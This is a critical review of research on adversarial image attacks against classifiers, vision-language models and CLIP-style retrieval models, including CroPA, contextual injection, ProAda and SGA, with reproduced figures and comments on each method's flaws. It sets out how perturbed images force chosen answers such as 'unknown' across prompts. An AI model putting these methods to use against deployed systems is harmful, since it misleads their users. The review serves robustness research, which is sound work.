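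But the fixed-prompt version was a weak baseline. Ye and colleagues also adapted an older generative attack, UAN, to use CLIP as its surrogate, and it reduced the same ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.3% on ImageNet. The full method beat UAN by 12 points. Overtraining may explain some of the remaining gain, because on CIFAR-10 the fixed-prompt attack transferred better early in training than at the end. Stopping it earlier would have made the comparison fairer.

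Adding the prompt updates to GAMA had a much smaller effect. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 22.3% to 20.4% and a vision transformer's from 38.3% to 35.9%, while a VGG-16's rose from 3.1% to 3.4%.

### Giving the generator text as an input

In the attacks described so far, text affects only the training. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces CGNC, a generator that takes text as an input, so a single generator can produce perturbations for many target classes. To make a model label a photograph "sea lion", an attacker gives the generator the photograph and CLIP's embedding of "a photo of a sea lion".

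CGNC uses the embedding in two places. A small network compresses it from 512 entries to 16 and joins it to the image features. Later, cross-attention layers combine the full embedding with the features from which the generator builds the perturbation. The training loss only rewards perturbations that make the surrogate classifier choose the target class, and it contains no text.

Earlier generators that handled many classes, such as C-GSP, identified the target with a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the class. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, a budget of 16 and eight target classes, C-GSP averaged a 41.8% success rate across VGG-16, GoogleNet and Inception-v3, while CGNC averaged 59.7%.

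Less than half of that difference came from replacing the one-hot vector with text. A version of CGNC with one-hot vectors and no cross-attention reached 51.7%. Using CLIP's text embeddings raised this to 53.6%, with gains of 0.1, 3.2 and 2.3 points on the three victims. The cross-attention layers added the remaining 6.1 points. These layers carry text, but the study did not test them with one-hot vectors, so the benefit could come from a better way of feeding any class information into the generator.

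JPEG compression was a poor defence against this larger budget, reducing CGNC's success rate on DenseNet-121 only from 85.7% to about 80%. Adversarial training worked better, as the attack's success rate was 53.4% on an ordinary Inception-v3 and 22.2% on an adversarially trained one.

### Do newer attacks keep the text?

Some attacks still use text guidance. *Generative Attack in Complex Real-world Scenarios* keeps CLIP's text encoder but criticises choosing prompts at random and limiting each scene to two classes, as GAMA does. It clusters the objects in a scene and uses the clusters to select the text. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) places the names of the source, target and unwanted classes in random templates, and uses the differences between the resulting text embeddings as directions for moving the image's features.

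Other recent generative attacks, such as DSVA, use no text. *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) guides the generator with a second photograph, from another class. This cut the victim models' average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft to 40.34%, compared with 52.69% for BIA. The figure is not comparable with PDCL-Attack's because the victims in *AIM* had a clean accuracy of only 82.76%. In a targeted test with one class, the attack succeeded about 51% of the time when the guide was chosen by its CLIP score, compared with 57% when it was chosen at random.

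*NAT* allows a closer comparison because it uses the same surrogate, budget and three datasets as PDCL-Attack, and its BIA baseline scores almost the same. LTP strongly disturbs only a few of the 512 channels in the attacked layer, so NAT's generators attack the most promising channels one by one. With no text and a single attempt per image, NAT cut cross-domain accuracy to 40.94%, 3 points lower than PDCL-Attack did.

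NAT used a separate model, DenseNet-121, to rank the channels. Ranking them with the surrogate instead made little difference in a test that allowed 40 attempts per image, where accuracy was 14.6% rather than 13.6%. NAT still did poorly against vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, a single attempt changed the predicted label of 18.0% of images, compared with 19.2% for BIA.

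## Can optimising the prompt make one image mislead a model on many questions?

A generative vision-language model takes a question along with the image, unlike the classifiers that GAMA and PDCL-Attack target, and the attacker cannot know what a user will ask. A model that misnames an animal in an adversarial image may still correctly answer "Is there grass in the image?". Luo and colleagues designed CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack) to improve cross-prompt transfer, which is the ability of one image to mislead a model across different prompts.

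### The objective

By default, CroPA is set up to make the model answer "unknown" to every prompt. Luo and colleagues chose this word because models rarely produce it in these tasks. The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the target text, so it falls as "unknown" becomes more likely.

They compared CroPA with two baselines. Single-P computes the perturbation with one written prompt. Multi-P uses several and minimises the sum of their losses. CroPA starts from the same written prompts but also changes their embeddings:

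min over δᵥ, max over δₜ: L( f(x + δᵥ, t + δₜ), T ), subject to ‖δᵥ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, t the embedding of the prompt, T the target text, and δᵥ and δₜ the changes to image and prompt. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the prompts at random.
2. Take a gradient step on the pixels that lowers the loss.
3. After every N steps, take a gradient step on the prompt's embedding that raises the loss.
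4. Move any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

At the end, the attacker keeps the image and discards the prompt changes, because the user will type an ordinary question. The image and prompt updates therefore have to oppose each other. If both lowered the loss, part of the attack's effect would come from the prompt changes and would be lost when the attacker discarded them.

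Suppose that, for one prompt, the image leads the model to give "unknown" a probability of 0.82, a loss of 0.20. A change to the prompt's embedding lowers the probability to 0.30, a loss of 1.20. Further changes to the image then raise it to 0.67, a loss of 0.40. The image now works for an embedding on which it failed before, and real questions that the attacker never tried may have similar embeddings. CroPA makes an image robust to altered prompts by the same logic that adversarial training uses to make a model robust to altered images.

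For an untargeted attack, both signs change. The image moves the model away from its original answer, and the prompt moves it back.

### How much do the prompt changes add?

Luo and colleagues used COCO photographs, a budget of 16 and four kinds of prompt. General questions could apply to any photograph ("Any bicycles visible in this image?"), while specific ones concern the photograph in question. The other prompts ask for a one-word label or a caption. These are the success rates on Flamingo with the target "unknown", counting only exact matches:

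| Attack | General questions | Specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-P, 1 prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Multi-P, 10 prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| CroPA, 10 prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

Most of the improvement over Single-P came from using more written prompts, which added 40 points. Changing their embeddings added another 12.

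However, adding more written prompts soon brought little improvement. Multi-P reached 56% with five prompts and only 60% with 100, while CroPA reached 70% with five. With a single prompt, CroPA reached 44%, twice the Single-P figure but less than Multi-P with five. An attacker therefore needs a few written prompts to start with, but gains more from optimising them than from writing dozens more.

The gain on Flamingo was 25 points for general questions but only 3 for captions. This gap may be specific to Flamingo, because the gains on BLIP-2 were 18 and 17 points.

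The gain also depended on the budget and the target. With a budget of 8, CroPA led Multi-P by only 6 points overall (45% to 39%) but was weaker on classification and captioning. Its lead was 24 points for the target "not sure" but 2 points for "I do not know". Luo and colleagues found no link between a target's success rate and its meaning or length. The target "metaphor", an odd answer to a question about a photograph, had a success rate of 87%, compared with 55% for "not sure".

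Randomly rotating the image before the model received it was a weak defence. It lowered CroPA's success rate from 74% to 70% and Multi-P's from 62% to 54%. Giving Flamingo two extra images as worked examples had the same effect on both.

### Why might it work?

The attack is sensitive to how fast the prompt changes. In a variant that updates image and prompt equally often, the optimisation did not converge with a prompt step size of 0.01. Of the five sizes tested, 0.001 gave the highest success rate, though not the lowest final loss. At around 500 iterations, the loss rose slightly while the success rate rose sharply. Luo and colleagues explain that harder prompts raise the loss but also make the attack generalise better.

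Updating the prompt less often makes larger steps safe. The standard version of CroPA does this and reached 74%, against 71% with equal updates, so the schedule matters less than updating the prompt at all.

To further explain CroPA's results, Luo and colleagues mapped the prompt embeddings in two dimensions. The changed prompts barely overlapped with the originals and covered a wider area than the originals and a second set of written prompts combined. They infer that CroPA reaches embeddings that no written prompt would.

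Another of their results complicates this account. When they replaced each changed token with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, they recovered the original prompt every time, so the changes were small compared with the distance between words. The map uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances or areas, so it can make a small, consistent shift look like a large gap. The prompts may have moved only slightly, but in the directions that hurt the attack most. The paper does not test random changes of the same size, which would have been a useful control.

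*GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same idea in reverse, searching for one prompt that misleads a model on many images. The method alternates between making images on which the prompt works badly and improving the prompt on those images. The paper reports success rates more than 30% higher than those of earlier prompt attacks.

### Do the questions matter?

CroPA computes its loss on the language model's output, which depends heavily on the question. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied an untargeted attack on an earlier part of the model and found that the choice of questions hardly mattered.

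QAVA mainly attacks InstructBLIP, which sends the image features and the question through a module called a Q-Former. The Q-Former extracts image features relevant to the question and passes 32 vectors to the language model. QAVA changes the image so that these vectors move away from their clean values, using questions drawn at random from a large dataset, most of which are unrelated to the image.

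The test used 32 photographs, with 50 questions per photograph, and a budget of 8. A lower score means a stronger attack, and the clean score was 78.0.

| Questions used to compute the perturbation | Loss on the language model's output | Loss on the Q-Former's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 test questions | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |

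With the output loss, knowing the test questions improved the attack by 12 points over using 25 random questions. With the Q-Former loss, knowing them gave no advantage, and one irrelevant question worked almost as well as 25.

This suggests that an attack needs many different prompts mainly because of where it measures the loss. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can disturb the image information before the language model uses it, much as feature distortion does. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with no question, so the experiment can't show whether even the one random question helped. The result also doesn't make CroPA redundant, because moving the vectors away from their clean values does not make the model say "unknown".

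### What the reproduction confirmed and changed

*Revisiting CroPA* repeated the main experiments with the original code. With "unknown" as the target text on Flamingo, Single-P reached 29%, Multi-P 61% and CroPA 77%, close to the published 22%, 62% and 74%. CroPA also beat Multi-P for the other five target texts in that experiment.

CroPA's average lead over Multi-P across the six targets was smaller in the reproduction, at 10 points instead of the original paper's 14. For the target "not sure", the lead fell from 24 points to 11, and success on captions fell from 17% to 0.1%. But for "unknown", the lead grew from 12 points to 16, largely because CroPA did better on captions (42% instead of 34%).

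Two other findings held only on average. The overall success rate rose with more iterations, as in the original paper, but the rates for individual tasks rose and fell. CroPA also still had the higher overall success rate, 66% against 57%, when Flamingo received two example images. On captions, however, those examples cut CroPA's success rate from 42% to 3%. In the original paper, they cut it only from 34% to 26%.

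The reproduction also tested a better starting point for CroPA. A diffusion model generates an image from the target text, and the attacker first alters the photograph to move its encoder features towards those of the generated image. CroPA then continues as usual. With "unknown" as the target text on BLIP-2, the reported success rate rose from 77% to 90%.

This gain is doubtful. In the BLIP-2 table, the Multi-P and CroPA results for "unknown" and "I am sorry" are identical to those for Flamingo in all four tasks, to four decimal places. The baselines seem to have come from the wrong model. Luo and colleagues reported 86% for CroPA on BLIP-2, which would make the improvement about 4 points.

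The computation required limits how much anyone can test. CroPA took more than six hours to alter 50 images on a GPU with 48 GB of memory.

### Placing the target in the context

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, used an approach that doesn't need a varied set of prompts. It builds on the observation that a false description in the prompt can override the picture. When they put a sentence such as "this image shows a dog" before the question, BLIP-2 followed it in 74% of cases. With "unknown" in place of "dog", this fell to 11%.

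Their Contextual Injection Attack (CIA) tries to get the same effect through pixels alone. A language model predicts a next token at every position in its input, including the positions that hold the image and the prompt. CIA changes the image so that these predictions also favour the target. Its loss has three parts:

L = α [ β · L_image + (1 − β) · L_text ] + (1 − α) · L_output

L_image is low when the model predicts "dog" at the image positions. L_text is low when it predicts a description such as "this image shows a dog" at the prompt positions, which the attacker fills with a meaningless character. L_output is the usual loss on the answer. With α and β both set to 0.6, the weights are 0.36 for L_image, 0.24 for L_text and 0.40 for L_output.

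The table shows success rates on BLIP-2 with a budget of 16, averaged over 21 target words:

| Attack | Classification | Captioning | Questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-P | 61.0% | 51.8% | 28.5% | 47.1% |
| CroPA | 83.0% | 71.7% | 47.8% | 67.5% |
| CIA, image part only | 61.0% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 48.7% |
| CIA, text part only | 54.2% | 48.9% | 30.8% | 44.7% |
| CIA, both parts | 93.0% | 85.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% |

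Each part alone did about as well as Multi-P, and the two together beat CroPA by 16 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack is effective because it changes both contexts. They may be right, but they do not make clear whether the single-part versions kept the output loss. If those versions left it out, nothing in them directly rewarded the target answer, and the jump to 83.5% would be partly due to restoring that loss.

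The wording at the prompt positions seems to matter little, although changing the filler from a plus sign to an exclamation mark raised success from 82.0% to 89.1%, a large effect for a character with no relevant meaning. The target matters more. CIA averaged 92.5% for common objects and 73.4% for emotional words and short replies. An encoder has learned what a dog looks like, but "bad" has no standard appearance, and CIA reached only 37.0% for it, against 62.5% for CroPA.

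*Revisiting CroPA*, a reproduction study, found the opposite ranking on BLIP-2, with success rates of 37% for CIA and 80% for CroPA, averaged over its own targets. Results for CroPA also differ between studies. For the target "unknown" on BLIP-2 with the same budget, Yang and colleagues reported 55.5% and Luo and colleagues 86%. One possible reason is how each study counts success. CIA trains the model to describe the target in a sentence, and one of its published examples of success is "A dog in this image", which an exact-match test for "dog" would reject. Neither ranking is reliable until someone compares both attacks under both ways of counting success.

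### Images that block only some questions

An image that makes a model answer "unknown" can also protect the privacy of the people in it, but CroPA's images block harmless questions too. In October 2026, Bai, Ren and colleagues presented ProAda in *Answer It or Not?*. ProAda computes an image that blocks questions about private details, such as a person's age, but leaves answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

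ProAda alternates between two goals. For private questions, it uses CroPA's opposed updates with the target "unknown". For ordinary questions, it pulls the model's answer back towards the one for the clean image. A small classifier checks each changed prompt embedding and rejects the change if the prompt no longer counts as private. Without this check, a private question could come to resemble an ordinary one, and ProAda would then optimise the image to block ordinary questions.

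Bai and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on 200 photographs, with 240 private questions and 190 ordinary ones. ProAda used only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the ordinary ones to compute the images. In the table, Multi-P and CroPA used only private questions.

| Attack | Private questions answered "unknown" | Ordinary answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-P | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| CroPA | 91.3% | 55.3% |
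| ProAda | 93.0% | 92.4% |

The first two rows are better evidence for CroPA's mechanism than the embedding maps. Neither attack used ordinary questions, yet CroPA changed 45% of the answers to them, compared with only 18% for Multi-P. Optimising the prompts therefore extended the attack to questions on other subjects.

Bai and colleagues also removed each part of ProAda in turn, using a version that gives both kinds of question equal weight. Without the prompt updates, blocking fell from 80.6% to 65.0%. With the updates but without the check, it fell to 71.5%, and the share of ordinary answers preserved fell from 95.5% to 61.7%. The second result fits the idea that unchecked prompts drift. The first result should be treated with some caution because its three reported figures also appear in another table as the result for the target "maybe", so one entry may be a copying error.

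Simple image processing weakened the protection. Rotating the images cut ProAda's blocking rate from 93.0% to 62.0% and CroPA's from 91.3% to 51.8%. Luo and colleagues found a much smaller effect from rotation on Flamingo. Blurring, added noise, brightness changes and coarser colours reduced ProAda's rate to 80% to 82%.

### Does the image work on another model?

In all these tests, the attacker computed the image on the same model that later answered the questions. CroPA's success rate was near zero when its images were transferred to clearly different architectures. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, Luo and colleagues give a rate of around 10%, but their detailed results show 8% in one direction and 6% in the other. Multi-P's rates were 2% and 4%. On general questions, where the prompt updates had helped most on Flamingo, CroPA's transfer rates were 0% and 1%.

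Luo and colleagues reply that methods for improving transfer between models are separate from theirs, so an attacker could add them to CroPA. They left this for later work, and two studies have since tried it.

*Revisiting CroPA* added a term that acts on the vision encoder. It pulls the attention layers' value vectors, which carry the content of each image patch, towards those of a generated picture of the target text. The study then counted how often the victim failed to give the correct answer:

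| Surrogate and victim | Multi-P | CroPA | CroPA with encoder term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP | 23% | 51% | 69% |
| BLIP-2 to LLaVA | 9% | 30% | 53% |
| BLIP-2 to Flamingo | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| InstructBLIP to BLIP-2 | 12% | 23% | 49% |
| Flamingo to BLIP-2 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The extra term helped with every pair, which supports the reply. But the improvement came from matching image features, and text was used only to generate the picture. Transfer to and from Flamingo stayed low even with the extra term.

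These rates are also untargeted, so they cannot be compared with the original 8% and 6%. Untargeted success can be far more common than targeted success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested universal attacks with a budget of 16 on four open models and found that 66.4% of outputs changed, but fewer than 1% contained any trace of the chosen target.

Bai and colleagues measured both kinds of success. They computed ProAda images on BLIP-2, tested them on InstructBLIP, and added five established transfer methods one at a time.

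| Method added | Any change in the answer | Answer became "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Momentum (accumulates gradients over steps) | 38.9% | 7.1% |
| Diverse inputs (randomly resizes the image) | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| Translation-invariant gradients | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 44.2% | 0.4% |
| Logit loss (raises the target's raw score) | 50.5% | 17.3% |

All five methods lowered the untargeted rate, and only the logit loss clearly raised the targeted rate, to 17.3%, so adding a standard method is not the easy remedy that the reply implies. However, ProAda must also preserve some answers, which may interfere with methods designed for ordinary attacks, so this is not quite the test Luo and colleagues had in mind.

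The reply also reported that CroPA's success rate was again near zero when the perturbation was transferred to other images. *Revisiting CroPA* computed a single perturbation over many photographs, which changed 44% of answers on new photographs. Blending each training photograph with crops of itself and with another photograph raised this to 71%. Both figures are for untargeted attacks and come from the best iteration.

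It is also unclear whether optimising the prompts helps with other models. In the table from *Revisiting CroPA*, CroPA beat Multi-P by 28 points in transfer from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP. Bai and colleagues compared the two attacks on private questions, again counting any changed answer as a success. CroPA led by 7 points on InstructBLIP and 4 on LLaVA, but trailed Multi-P by 4 on MiniGPT-4.

The oldest remedy for weak targeted transfer is to compute the images on several surrogate models at once. Neither study did this with CroPA. It was planned for *Revisiting CroPA*, but the models needed more GPU memory than was available.

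## What do captions add when attacking image-text matching models?

CroPA and its successors attack models that write answers. An image-text matching model such as CLIP should instead match a photograph to its own caption, so the obvious way to use text in an attack is to move the image's embedding away from those of its captions.

An attacker might use the captions only to compute the image perturbation, so the victim model receives an altered image and unaltered text. Most of the attacks below also change the wording of the text the victim receives. This requires control of the victim's text input, which is a stronger assumption than altering the image alone. The headline success rates usually combine the effects of the image and text changes.

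### The retrieval task

Most of these studies test retrieval on Flickr30K, using 1,000 photographs with five captions each. In text retrieval, the model receives a photograph and ranks all 5,000 captions. In image retrieval, it receives a caption and ranks the photographs. An attacker who alters images and captions therefore controls both the query and the collection the model searches.

CLIP ranks image-text pairs by cosine similarity. ALBEF and TCL use similarity to make a shortlist, then pass each shortlisted pair through another network that combines image and text. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but different training objectives, so attacks transfer easily from ALBEF to TCL but less easily from ALBEF to CLIP.

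Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are for text retrieval, and an attack succeeds if no correct caption ranks first any more. This criterion is lenient, because an attack succeeds even if a correct caption ranks second.

### Co-Attack: one image, one altered caption

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) noticed in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* that separate changes to an image and its text can cancel out. In one example, ALBEF classified whether a sentence followed from an image. Altering the image alone changed the model's answer, but altering the image and sentence independently did not.

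Their Co-Attack changes the text first, because words are discrete and gradient steps cannot adjust them gradually. A method called BERT-Attack uses a language model to replace one word of the caption. The attacker then perturbs the image to suit the altered caption. For CLIP, the gradient steps raise:

L( I(x′), I(x) ) + α · L( I(x′), T(t′) )

I and T are the image and text encoders, x′ and t′ are the altered image and caption, L is KL divergence and α is 3. The first term is feature distortion, and the second pushes the altered image away from the altered caption.

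With a perturbation budget of 2 and CLIP as both surrogate and victim, changing one word succeeded 19.6% of the time and perturbing the image succeeded 56.2% of the time. Making both changes separately raised the success rate to 64.0%, and Co-Attack, which coordinates them, added about 10 points to reach 73.8%. With ALBEF on COCO, however, Co-Attack reached only 58.8%, compared with 60.5% for the separate changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer.

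Later papers report a rate of 93.3% for the same attack on CLIP. The gap seems to come from whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the queries CLIP originally answered correctly. In another group's test of Co-Attack, CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 7.3%, a loss of 74 points, or about 91% of the queries it had originally answered correctly.

### Set-level Guidance Attack: several captions and sizes

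Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, tested transfer and found that Co-Attack's coordination no longer helped. From ALBEF to TCL, with a budget of 2, separate changes succeeded 17.6% of the time and Co-Attack 15.2%. Their own attack, SGA, reached 45.4%. It has three steps:

1. Change one word in each of the image's five captions, to make the caption less similar to the clean image.
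2. Perturb the image so that, at five different sizes, it is far from all five altered captions.
3. Change one word of the caption again, this time to move it away from the altered image.

The loss in the second step is the sum of the cosine similarities between every caption and every resized image. Suppose an image has two captions with embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). For an attack that uses only the first caption, moving the image to (0.6, −0.8) is as good as moving it to (−0.6, 0.8), since both have a cosine of 0 with that caption. But (0.6, −0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with the second caption, so the model would still match the image to a correct caption. At (−0.6, 0.8) the cosine with the second caption is −0.96, so a loss that includes both captions is much lower there. Because the loss adds the cosines, five captions have the same effect as one caption with their average embedding.

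In the supplement to *Set-level Guidance Attack*, extra captions added about 6 points to transfer from ALBEF to TCL, while resizing the image added about 12. SGA reached 45.9% with five captions and five image sizes, compared with 40.0% with one caption and five sizes, and 34.0% with five captions and only the original size. With all five sizes, a second caption raised the result from 40.0% to 45.5%, and the other three added almost nothing.

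Neither explains the rest of SGA's lead over Co-Attack. There is no result for SGA with one caption and one image size, and it also uses a different loss and changes the caption a second time. Adding generic transfer methods to Co-Attack could also have closed some of the gap. Lu and colleagues call the benefit of these methods minimal, but momentum raised Co-Attack's success rate on TCL from 15.2% to 25.4%.

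The supplement also reports results for altering only one of the two inputs, again with ALBEF as the surrogate. The CLIP model in these results has a vision transformer.

| What the attacker alters | Co-Attack on TCL | SGA on TCL | Co-Attack on CLIP | SGA on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 4.6% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| Captions only | 9.4% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Both | 15.2% | 45.4% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

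On TCL, SGA's two changes reinforce each other, since the combined success rate is higher than the sum of the separate rates. On CLIP, most of the success comes from changing a word. An attacker who could alter only the image would succeed about 11% of the time instead of 33%. In image retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP, the uncoordinated changes did slightly better than SGA (45.2% against 44.2%), contrary to the paper's statement that SGA is superior in all black-box settings.

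Changing one word also rarely pushes all the correct captions far down the ranking. With BERT-Attack alone, TCL ranked a wrong caption first for 12.6% of photographs, but all the correct captions fell out of the top ten for only 0.9%. Under SGA, they all fell out for 16.5%.

### Do several captions explain failed transfers?

Lu and colleagues report that about half of transfer failures happen because an image pushed away from one caption on the surrogate still matches another of its captions on the victim. They designed SGA around this finding.

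The count started with images that ALBEF matched to none of their captions. TCL matched 50.5% of the images made with Co-Attack to one of their other captions, compared with 46.8% of those made with separate changes and 28.9% of those made with SGA. On the two CLIP models, the figures for the two older attacks were 41% to 43%.

These are shares of the attacks that succeeded on the surrogate, not of those that failed on the victim, so they do not show that the extra captions caused half the failures. Of the Co-Attack images that no longer matched the attacked caption on ALBEF, 59% still matched it on TCL. In these cases the perturbation failed to transfer even against the caption it was made for, which suggests a simpler cause than the extra captions. The modest gain from adding captions in the ablation fits this explanation better than the paper's.

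### Feature Guidance Attack: captions in place of feature distortion

SGA combines several changes, so it is hard to tell what text contributes to the image perturbation. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test. Its Feature Guidance Attack (FGA) replaces the loss in a feature distortion attack on the image with one based on text.

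The attacker collects a set of texts and embeds each as a guiding vector w. If v is the embedding of the altered image and c one of its matching captions, the attack raises:

−ln [ exp(v · w_c) / Σⱼ exp(v · wⱼ) ]

This is the usual classification loss with captions as the classes, and the attack averages it over all the matching captions. Suppose a photograph of a cat has dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with the texts "cat", "dog" and "lorry". The fractions in the formula are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the gradient moves v away from "cat" with a weight of 0.33 and towards "dog" and "lorry" with weights of 0.24 and 0.09.

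The attack therefore moves the image's features toward the nearest wrong text. Feature distortion only moves them away from the clean features, not toward any particular text. Zheng and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, where CLIP usually gave the altered image the label it had ranked second for the clean image.

With a perturbation budget of 2 and the same CLIP model as surrogate and victim, the loss made a large difference. These are the shares of photographs for which a correct caption still ranked first, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

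| Attack on the image | Correct caption still first |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Feature distortion | 25.6% |
| FGA, 80 COCO category names | 16.6% |
| FGA, 1,000 ImageNet category names | 11.5% |
| FGA, all captions in the test | 0.0% |

None of the attacks in the table altered any text, yet the last result is better than Co-Attack's 7.3%, which also required an altered caption. More detailed text clearly helped, but the last row overstates the method's effectiveness because the attacker used the same captions that CLIP then had to rank. Using captions of the same photographs written by other people would have been a fairer test. Category names avoid this problem, and FGA still beat feature distortion when it used them.

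Even so, the advantage may not depend on language. Zheng and colleagues also tried FGA on SimCLR, an image encoder trained without text, using the average image features of each CIFAR-10 class as guiding vectors. FGA again beat feature distortion. The advantage may come from having labelled directions to move away from and towards, which captions conveniently supply.

### Adding altered text to FGA

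FGA-T, the version with altered text, first changes one word in each caption. It then pushes the image away from both the original and the altered captions. For tasks in which ALBEF or BEiT-3, another fused model, combines the image and text, the guiding vectors are the weights of the task's final classifier instead of caption embeddings. The table shows accuracy after each attack, with the same model as surrogate and victim:

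| Attack | Does the sentence follow from the image? | Questions about an image | Does the sentence fit two images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| One word changed | 55.1% | 45.5% | 69.6% |
| Feature distortion on the image | 42.7% | 52.8% | 63.1% |
| FGA on the image | 5.7% | 48.7% | 0.9% |
| FGA-T, both altered | 2.8% | 35.5% | 0.5% |

In the first and third tasks, the new image loss accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. In question answering, it barely improved on feature distortion, and changing one word of the question did more damage than either image attack. This is unsurprising, since changing a word can change the question's meaning.

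For transfer, Zheng and colleagues added SGA's resizing to FGA-T, then momentum. With a budget of 2, the success rates were:

| Surrogate and victim | SGA | FGA-T with resizing | Momentum added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 45.8% | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| TCL to ALBEF | 49.6% | 44.8% | 50.8% |
| ALBEF to CLIP | 33.6% | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| CLIP to TCL | 14.9% | 14.1% | 15.0% |

FGA-T with resizing was weaker than SGA in two of these four rows, although the paper presents it as an improvement for transfer. From ALBEF to TCL, the new loss added 1 point, while momentum, which uses no text, added 5. The comparison slightly disadvantages FGA-T because SGA changes the caption a second time. The paper does not test transfer for FGA with unaltered text, so it is unknown whether FGA's large advantage on the surrogate carries over to other models.

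### Sampling along the optimisation path

Two later attacks are designed to keep the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. DRA, the intersection-region attack (2024), and SA-AET, the evolution-triangle attack (2025), compute gradients on mixtures of the clean image, the altered image from an earlier step and the current altered image. For example, if a pixel has values of 120, 123 and 126 in these images, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a mixed value of 123.9. The gradient then has to be useful across the whole triangle between the three images, rather than only at the current one.

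Both attacks still alter the captions. SA-AET also compares images and text in a feature space meant to leave out image details unrelated to the caption.

### SADCA: mismatched captions and repeated rounds

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, argue that these attacks coordinate image and text only once or twice, and that they push images away from the right captions without pulling them towards wrong ones. Their attack, SADCA, pushes and pulls over five rounds.

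Before the first round, the attacker prepares some comparison material. This includes 20 random images and 20 random captions that do not match the photograph. It also includes a "positive" image, made by perturbing the photograph to fit its captions better. Each round then has two parts:

1. Change one word in each caption, choosing the word that makes the caption less similar to the current altered image and the positive image, and more similar to the mismatched images.
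2. Take ten gradient steps on the image, making it less similar to its original and altered captions and more similar to the mismatched captions.

For the image, the attack lowers:

Σ cos(v, matching caption) − λ · Σ cos(v, mismatched caption)

Here v is the altered image's embedding and λ is 0.2. The five matching captions have a total weight of 5 and the 20 mismatched ones a total weight of 4, so the pull towards the mismatched captions is weighted almost as heavily as the push away from the matching ones. The loss adds the cosines, so the 20 random captions act like a single averaged caption that describes no particular scene, whereas FGA's loss favours the nearest wrong caption.

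The choice of mismatched captions and images mattered little. With a convolutional CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, the attack succeeded 51.4% of the time with random mismatches, 49.4% with the most similar and 47.8% with the least similar.

SADCA also varies its inputs, which the paper calls semantic augmentation. At every gradient step, it takes ten random crops of the image, each covering 40% to 80% of the image's area, then enlarges them and applies a random change such as a rotation or flip. It also joins altered captions in random pairs.

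Li and colleagues used a budget of 8, four times that of the earlier papers, so their figures are not comparable with those above. They also combined older attacks with SIA, an image transformation developed for attacks on classifiers, and gave them 50 gradient steps to match SADCA. ALBEF was the surrogate in every row:

| Attack | TCL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, feature distortion | 24.0% | 10.7% |
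| Captions only, one word changed | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| Co-Attack | 39.5% | 29.8% |
| SGA | 87.9% | 36.7% |
| DRA | 91.6% | 46.3% |
| SA-AET | 96.4% | 55.6% |
| SGA with SIA, 50 steps | 99.4% | 49.8% |
| SA-AET with SIA, 50 steps | 99.6% | 75.7% |
| SADCA with SIA in place of its own augmentation | 99.6% | 70.6% |
| SADCA | 98.5% | 81.1% |

On TCL, the best attacks all succeed close to 100% of the time, and SADCA is slightly behind two older attacks that use SIA. The results on CLIP are more informative, since Co-Attack hardly beats changing one word there, even with the larger image budget.

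The rows with SIA help separate the effect of SADCA's loss from that of its augmentation. With the same transformation and number of steps, SADCA beat SGA by 21 points on CLIP, so its repeated rounds and mismatched examples probably help, although its use of momentum may account for some of the gain. But under those conditions it trailed SA-AET by 5 points. It beat SA-AET only with its own augmentation, which added about 10 points and consists mostly of cropping and altering images.

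Image augmentation was important for the older attacks too. Taking 50 steps instead of 10 lowered SGA's success on TCL from 87.9% to 84.2%, a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. With SIA, success was 94.1% at 10 steps and 99.4% at 50, using the same captions throughout.

SADCA's attacks also disrupt results below the top one. On CLIP, they pushed every correct caption out of the top ten for 55.1% of photographs, compared with 12.4% for SGA and 52.1% for SA-AET with SIA and 50 steps. Computing the attacks took 4.4 hours for SADCA, 0.8 for SGA and 11.1 for that version of SA-AET.

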